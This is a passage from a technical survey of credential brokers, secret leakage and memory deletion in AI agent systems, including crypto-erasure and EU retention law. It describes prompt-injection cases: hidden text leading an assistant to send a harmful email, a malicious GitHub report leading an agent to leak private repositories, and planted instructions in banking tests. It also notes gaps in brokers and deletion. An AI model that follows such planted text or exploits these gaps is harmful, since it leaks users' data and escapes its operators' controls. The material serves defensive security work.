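The researchers compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. The tests used fixed prompts and sent requests to real servers on the local machine. The confidence intervals imply about 100 runs for each misuse and ordinary test.

| Test | Two systems with direct access | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web key revealed when a prompt asks for it | 100% | 0% |
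| SSH key revealed when a prompt asks for it | 0% | 0% |
| Key used for a forbidden server, path or command | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary request completed | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row separates CapSeal from the others, and that result was nearly certain in advance because an agent can't print a key it never received. The third row matters more for judging the broker's checks, but the systems with direct access didn't misuse their keys either. The test therefore doesn't show whether CapSeal's limits would have stopped an agent that tried to misuse its access.

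CapSeal adds negligible delay. The median web request took 0.309 milliseconds, compared with 0.160 without a broker, and the median SSH command took 7.678 milliseconds, compared with 7.470. Each figure comes from 500 measured runs, with no model calls and with the SSH connection already open. Jin and colleagues report that CapSeal had lower median times than two rival designs, which they rebuilt from public descriptions. But its 95th-percentile time for SSH commands was the highest of all, at 10.5 milliseconds, so the differences in SSH speed are probably noise.

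Kenney and colleagues tested a deployed product from their own company, Corvic. They ran code where an agent's code would run and searched for the key in environment variables, common file locations and the code's own outgoing request. They also called three services that return whatever they receive, to see whether the product had attached the key to requests that shouldn't carry it. All 16 checks came out as expected. One was a successful authenticated call to GitHub, which showed that the clean results weren't just due to the network being off. Sixteen checks on two connections can confirm that the basic design works but are too few to estimate a failure rate.

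A broker also makes one program very valuable to an intruder. CapSeal offers no protection against someone with full administrator rights on its machine, who could read the broker's memory. Kenney and colleagues recall that in 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets its customers had stored there. The company advised affected users to replace those secrets.

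### When the reply contains the secret

A broker keeps the token out of the agent's request, but the reply still goes to the model. If the mail server has a debugging page that returns the full request, the reply will include the token. Limiting where the token can be sent doesn't prevent this, because the mail server is the intended destination.

Ordinary error messages can also expose secrets. In Kenney and colleagues' test, a connection to FRED, an economic data service, failed because Corvic's product sent the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The error message reported only that the key was missing. But once somebody corrects the setting, the key will be part of the address, which programs often include in error messages and traces.

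A reply can also contain a new secret. When the broker logs in to a service with a password, the service may return a session token that opens the same account. A filter that looks for the password won't catch the token. Jin and colleagues treat such tokens as equivalent to the secret, so the broker has to recognise and withhold them. A service can also redirect a request to a different address, and a broker that doesn't check the address would resend the request there with the key attached. Kenney and colleagues say they didn't test redirects.

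CapSeal removes credentials from web replies and can limit the length of SSH output. In the researchers' example, the limit is 2,048 bytes, which is still enough for about forty 50-character keys. Unlike other filters, a broker can search for the exact secret it added instead of looking for text that resembles a secret, though it would still miss the secret in an encoded form.

The broker is safer if it returns only what the task needs. For a letter to Harlow, that could be "sent" and a message number, or "failed" and a general reason, with the full error in a log that the agent can't read. But this gives the model less information when something breaks. If the error is too vague, the model may search configuration files for the cause, so the files it can reach must not contain keys.

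### Four other ways to limit copies

Many firms use simpler measures, either instead of a broker or alongside one.

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Copies in code and commits | Any program the agent starts can read it |
| Short-lived, narrow token | How long a stolen copy works, and for what | Theft followed by immediate use |
| Pattern-based redaction | Copies in recognisable formats | Unusual or encoded secrets |
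| Telemetry without content | Copies in monitoring records | The context and every other log |
| Secret broker | Where and how the agent can use the secret | Harm within the permitted scope, and leaks in replies |

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program. Storing a key in one keeps it out of the source code, but the agent, or a malicious package it installs, can still print the key. Ganesan summarises a 2025 attack in which altered versions of Nx, a tool for building software, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code used AI command-line tools on those machines to search for secrets.

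A short-lived token limits the damage from old copies. If the firm's mail token expires after an hour, an intruder who finds it in last week's log can't use it. Expiry doesn't help against a thief who acts within seconds, or if the agent also holds a refresh token that can get a new one, as google-workspace did. The firm could also limit the token's permissions, for example by allowing it to send mail but not read it.

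Ganesan adds that a key in a vault or behind a broker is usually still a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use. Ganesan proposes tying each token to a private key that never leaves secure hardware, so a copy of the token is useless on its own. The service has to support this, and Ganesan hasn't yet built the full design.

Redaction programs search text for known formats, such as the fixed letters that begin some providers' keys, so they miss passwords with no special format. One skill in Chen and colleagues' sample contained a secret in Base64, a common way of rewriting data as letters and digits, and a search for the original characters wouldn't match it. Filtering only the log leaves the secret in the model's context, and the model can still copy it into an email.

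Qu and colleagues want systems to mark sensitive data when an agent reads it, keep the mark across sessions and block calls that would carry the data to an unauthorised destination. This approach wouldn't depend on the secret's format. Following the mark through a language model would be difficult, though, because the model may rewrite everything it reads. Qu and colleagues set out the requirement in a position paper and don't test a way to meet it.

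### What telemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for telemetry. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, programs should not record instructions, messages or model outputs unless the operator chooses to. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. A record of a model call can still show the model, the number of tokens and the type of any error.

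Operators who need the content can put it in the telemetry itself or store it separately and record only a reference. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for sensitive data in production systems, because the operator can then restrict who reads it. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for the conventions. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, the text there is still in development and content capture remains optional.

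These defaults apply only to software that follows them, and a harness can keep its own complete transcript whatever the telemetry settings are, as Browser Use does. The defaults also leave out evidence. With content capture off, Carol's telemetry would show that the assistant called the mail tool, but not who received the letter.

A broker eases this conflict. If the model only has a handle, its tool calls contain the handle instead of the token, so the firm can log their arguments in full without storing the token. The broker can also be a second writer for every action that needs a credential. In Ganesan's design, it signs a record of each request it allows or refuses, with a key the agent can't use. Alice's plan for March would still be in the logged text, since no broker replaces confidential facts with handles.

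### Misusing a secret without reading it

However, an attacker may not need the key to do harm. If hidden text in a document causes the assistant to send a harmful letter, the broker will add the token and send it.

Let $A(k)$ be the set of actions that a key $k$ permits at the service. A thief with a copy can do anything in $A(k)$ from any computer until somebody revokes the key. An attacker who controls an agent that has only the handle is limited to

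$$A(k) \cap S(h)$$

and only while the handle is live. That is a real reduction if the scope $S(h)$ is small. If the broker allows every request to the right server, $S(h)$ contains all of $A(k)$, and the attacker can do as much as the thief for as long as the session lasts.

Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which someone posted a malicious report in a public GitHub repository, and an agent that read it copied material from private repositories into a public one. The attacker did not need to obtain the agent's token, which covered every repository the user could reach. A broker that checked only the destination server would have allowed each step, because all the traffic went to GitHub. Limiting the handle to the one public repository would have prevented the leak.

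Kenney and colleagues rate such risks before and after adding a broker, on a scale up to 25. The risk from a key pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These ratings are opinions, but it seems right that a broker reduces the second risk less, because a valid key with permission to delete files can still delete them.

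Narrower limits also block legitimate work. Kodathala tested the aiAuthZ gateway, which adds credentials only after approving a call, on simulated banking tasks with planted instructions. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked one genuine payment to a new recipient, because a list of approved recipients can't distinguish a thief's account from a new supplier's.

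A broker also has to choose the right account, so it should take the user's identity from the login. If it let the agent name any stored credential, the agent could act in another user's account, as happened with credentials found in memory.

The broker can request a person's approval for actions outside the routine. In Ganesan's design, it sends a description of the exact action to the person's phone, and the approval covers a digest of that action, so nobody can reuse it for another. This works only if the agent has to wait for approval. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups on GitHub and found that 165 of them (6.2%) approved broad categories of tool use in advance. One such entry lets the agent run any Python program without approval. The sample favours repositories that advertise agent tools, and the researchers studied only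 the files, not running agents. An agent with that Python permission could still read a key from any file it can reach, or send data over any open connection, without going through the broker.

Kodathala also concedes that a series of permitted calls can produce a result nobody wanted. The assistant is allowed to read Alice's notes when Alice asks and to write to Harlow when Bob asks. Bob's email would have passed every check in CapSeal, because Harlow is an approved recipient and the request had the right form, so CapSeal would have kept the mail token secret but still let the plan for March go out.

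## Deleting memory and log data without losing the evidence

The firm can't revoke Alice's plan for March as it could a leaked mail token, so it can only limit the damage by deleting stored copies. *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a security guide from the American policy institute RAND, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging memory that a system no longer needs. But Carol may need some of those copies. If the firm deletes every trace of the note, she can't show that the sentence in Bob's email came from the assistant's memory and not from Bob.

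Keeping everything is also risky, because a log detailed enough to trace the leak contains a copy of all three employees' data, which anyone with access to the log can read in full.

### Where a deleted note survives

Suppose the directors give up the plan and Alice deletes her note. By then the harness has merged it with Bob's note about late deliveries and Carol's note about an unpaid invoice to make a summary of suppliers for the whole team. It has also used that summary to write a profile of Harlow, which says the contract "ends in the spring". Both texts remain after the deletion, and the next person who asks about Harlow will probably get one of them.

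Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether a model would reveal information from such a leftover. They put an invented code in an agent's memory, had the harness build a summary, deleted the original message and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in none of 200 matched cases where the code had never been in memory. The summary joined the stored messages word for word, so the test doesn't show how often real summaries retain a secret. In another test, the complete code was gone but its three parts remained in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. Three small models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Searching the store for the deleted text would therefore miss some of what needs deleting.

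In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a language model write memories from them. The model copied 14 of the secrets verbatim into summaries or extracted facts. The researchers also found copies in the underlying storage. Deleted rows remained in unused parts of the database file, and the search index marked embeddings as deleted without removing them. Mem0's delete function wrote the old text into a history table.

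Users may not know how much a delete button removes. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), removing an item from ChatGPT's memory summaries doesn't guarantee that it is deleted from the chat history, and a user can't delete one prompt without deleting the whole conversation. Deleting a single prompt might not be enough, because later replies can repeat its content.

Some systems never delete the item. Ding and colleagues found that the usual approach is to rank old memories lower over time, which leaves them retrievable with the right query. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that hides outdated memories from normal searches but keeps every revision for auditing. Kumiho would suit Carol, but it wouldn't delete Alice's note.

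### Following the links to derived memories

The harness could find the summary and the profile if each derived item had provenance links to the items it came from. Deleting a note $n$ would then mean deleting

$$\text{Cl}(n) = \{n\} \cup \{\, d : n \text{ is an ancestor of } d \,\}$$

For Alice's note, this set contains the note, the team summary, the profile and the embeddings of all three. After deleting them, the harness can rebuild the summary from Bob's and Carol's notes and write a new profile from the rebuilt summary. Without links, the harness would have to identify "ends in the spring" as derived from what Alice said.

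When Saleh and colleagues deleted and rebuilt summaries in this way, the models recovered none of the codes. But their benchmark had a complete record of the links, which a real harness would have to create as it runs. Ameur and colleagues compare two ways to create one: linking each derived memory to the three items in the model's context that resemble it most, or to everything the model could see when it wrote the memory. The second method includes many items that had no influence, but it avoids guessing which ones did.

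Their system, LinEra, also avoids having to find each copy. It encrypts every memory and derives the key of a summary from the keys of its sources:

$$k_d = \text{KDF}\big(k_{p_1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, k_{p_m} \,\|\, F(S, t_d)\big)$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the sources of $d$, KDF is a key derivation function, and $F$ produces a separate value for each item's tag $t_d$ from a secret state $S$. The system can change $S$ so that it can never again calculate the value for one chosen tag, without changing any other values. If it does this for Alice's note, the keys for the note, the summary and the profile are all lost. Copies in backups become unreadable too. Engineers call this crypto-erasure, which means deleting data by destroying its key.

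To test LinEra, the researchers deleted the 35 messages containing secrets and gave a simulated attacker every file and all current keys. A secret counted as recovered even if the attacker learned only its topic, for example that someone had mentioned a door code.

| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered | Items erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 of 35 | 35 |
| Separate key for each item, no links | 22 of 35 | 35 |
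| LinEra, links to the three most similar items | 3 of 35 | 56 |
| LinEra, links to everything the model saw | 0 of 35 | 526 |

The last method erased about half of everything the model had written. If a memory depends on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, it survives with probability

$$(1-p)^f$$

With $p = 1\%$, a memory that depends on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that depends on 100 has a 37% chance. In a larger test with Qwen2.5-7B, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. With whole sessions, the score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8, then returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost memories from the surviving messages. Short extracts therefore leave far fewer memories to rewrite after a deletion,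 but they also led the model to copy secrets word for word more often, in 68 of 71 cases compared with 60 for whole sessions.

Even complete links from a disclosure to everything derived from it don't lead to independent evidence of the same fact. If Alice also asked the assistant for prices from three other paper suppliers and booked a meeting with one of them in February, a reader could guess the plan without her note. In *MemCut* (2026), Lin and colleagues tested this with 456 facts. After they deleted each disclosure and everything derived from it, ordinary searches led to the fact 12 to 50 percentage points less often. But a reader who received the remaining evidence directly could still work out 85% to 99% of the facts. They note that the benchmark uses controlled trails of evidence, so these rates may not apply to an ordinary office. Deleting all the independent evidence would also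 remove much of Alice's legitimate work.

Restoring a backup can undo a deletion. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that, before using an old snapshot, the system reapply every deletion and withdrawal of access made since the snapshot was taken. This requires a list of deleted items, but the list can contain identifiers without any of the deleted text.

### Destroying the text and keeping the chain

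Deleting a whole entry from a hash-chained log would break the chain. Crypto-erasure avoids this if the log keeps the text of each entry, its payload, outside the chain. For payload $m_i$ with its own key $k_i$, the harness calculates

$$c_i = \text{Enc}(k_i, m_i), \qquad d_i = H(m_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{meta}_i \,\|\, d_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the encrypted text, $d_i$ its digest, and $\text{meta}_i$ the details that stay readable, such as the time and the tool. Once the firm destroys $k_i$, nobody can read $c_i$. The chain still verifies because neither the key nor the encrypted text is part of $h_i$.

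The aiAuthZ gateway has a redaction function based on this separation. When entries pass their retention period, it clears the encrypted payloads, marks the rows as redacted and adds an entry recording the redaction. It never deletes a row. The row hashes cover decisions and content digests, so the chain still verifies. Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the gateway encrypts all its payloads under one master key, which it has to keep to decrypt the remaining ones. A backup made before the redaction may still contain the cleared payloads in encrypted form, and the master key would decrypt them. Making the backup copies unreadable too would require a separate key for each payload, deleted when the payload is cleared.

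Agent Flight Recorder does have a key for each event, but it derives them all from a key for the whole batch:

$$K_t = \text{KDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \text{KDF}(K_t, i)$$

Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting $k_{t,i}$ achieves nothing while $K_t$ exists, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. By the same formula, someone with the master secret can recalculate $K_t$. Destroying the batch key would also make the other events in the batch unreadable unless the firm first encrypted them under new keys. LinEra's function $F$ avoids this problem because it can disable one key and leave the rest working.

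### Why a plain digest can reveal a door code

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to send Harlow's driver the four-digit code for the warehouse door. The log keeps a digest of the code, and the firm later erases the code. Someone who has the log can still recover it by hashing all 10,000 possible codes and comparing the results with the stored digest. An ordinary laptop does this in well under a second. Hashing the whole message instead of the code hardly helps if the rest of the wording is predictable. The same attack works on any value with few possibilities, such as a date of birth or the name of one of the firm's suppliers.

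The solution is to add a salt, a long random value $s_i$ that the harness generates for each entry:

$$d_i = H(s_i \,\|\, m_i)$$

The harness encrypts the salt together with the payload and destroys both at once. With a 256-bit salt, an attacker would have to test each code with $2^{256}$ possible salts, which is infeasible. A salt left readable in the log, as is common for stored passwords, would not help because the attacker could include it in all 10,000 attempts.

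aiAuthZ hashes each user message with plain SHA-256, and Kodathala doesn't describe adding a salt. The gateway also issues a QR-code receipt containing a content hash for each accepted message. People can forward these receipts, so clearing the database doesn't remove every digest of a short, guessable message.

Sometimes a system needs to recognise a value after deleting it. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stops an agent from storing a deleted code again. The filter keeps a digest of the code, made with a secret key, and blocks any new memory that matches. It needs the key for as long as it runs, so a thief who got both the key and the digest could recover the deleted code by trying all 10,000 possibilities. The filter also recognises only the exact text and can't remove copies already in memory.

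### Opening one entry at a time

Separate keys also let Carol show an auditor part of the log. For an investigation of Bob's email, she could hand over the keys to three events out of a thousand. The auditor would decrypt those events, check each text against its digest, and use an inclusion proof to confirm that each event belongs to the anchored log. The other 997 would stay unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this works only in a cooperative audit. If a court orders the firm to surrender the batch key, whoever receives it can read the whole batch.

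Even one event may contain more than the auditor needs. To prove that an email went to Harlow, Carol would have to reveal its text as well, because the digest covers both the recipient and the text. If the harness salted and hashed each field separately, Carol could disclose the recipient and its salt without revealing the text.

Day-to-day access also needs limits. Lin and colleagues propose letting authorised auditors trace an item's full history and showing a redacted version to people with fewer rights. In Alice's firm, whoever maintains the harness could see times, tools and errors, but not message text. Carol could open a payload after recording a reason, and the log would record each time she did. The outside accountant who holds the anchors could also hold the keys, so that Carol couldn't browse her colleagues' conversations unnoticed.

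### What an auditor can't establish after erasure

An intact chain doesn't mean that the remaining evidence can answer a question. That depends on which fields the firm erased.

| Erased from the record of Bob's email | What the log can still show | What nobody can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the email | The assistant wrote to Harlow for Bob | Whether the email mentioned March |
| Recipient | The assistant sent an email for Bob | Whether it left the firm |
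| Text of the retrieved note | The harness gave Bob's run an item from Alice's conversation | What the item said |
| Link to the retrieved note | Bob asked for an email and the assistant sent it | Whether the information came from Bob or from memory |

For the leak about March, the link matters more than the text of the note. Harlow's manager can supply the email, and the link shows that the harness crossed from Alice's memory into Bob's run. The link also reveals much less than the note to anyone reading the log. So a firm could reasonably erase the text of retrieved notes early and keep the links longer.

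Other claims depend on the arguments themselves. Policy P-7, from Zhao's worked example, requires a grant that matches the recipient and the attachment. If the firm erases both after six months, a later auditor can't tell which emails complied and has to call the claim undecidable. The firm could check every email before erasing the arguments and keep a signed list of results. But the auditor would have to trust whoever made the list, and couldn't use it to answer questions the check didn't cover.

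Destroying the salt also prevents an auditor from matching a file to its log entry, even when the auditor has the right file. With a plain digest, an auditor could hash Harlow's copy of an attachment and confirm that it is the file in the log. The firm therefore has to decide for each field whether protecting a value, such as a door code, from guessing matters more than being able to confirm a match.

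### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers (Article 19) and deployers, the organisations that use the systems (Article 26(6)), to keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Zhao reports that, after the 2026 amendments, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

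The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 5 limits such data to what is necessary for its purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in several cases, for example when it is no longer needed. The exceptions include data that an organisation must process to meet a legal obligation, and data it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If Harlow threatened to sue, the firm could probably keep the record of Bob's email under the legal claims exception, though not necessarily every other prompt from the same week.

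The AI Act's retention period gives way to data protection law, while the GDPR's right to erasure gives way to legal obligations to keep data. Neither law specifies which fields of an agent's log must be kept when someone requests erasure in the second month of the retention period. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so it is unclear whether an agent's retrieved memories belong in the required log.

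It may be unclear which duties apply. An assistant that writes to paper suppliers is probably not high-risk, but it might be if the firm also used it to rank job applicants. The plan to drop Harlow concerns a company, so the GDPR may protect little more than the fact that Alice mentioned it. Carol's hospital appointment is personal data, but a team summary may mix it with information her colleagues want to keep.

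It is also unsettled whether crypto-erasure counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. If Carol's assistant booked her appointment, destroying the payload would remove the diagnosis, but the readable part of the entry might still show that she used a clinic's booking tool on the 12th.
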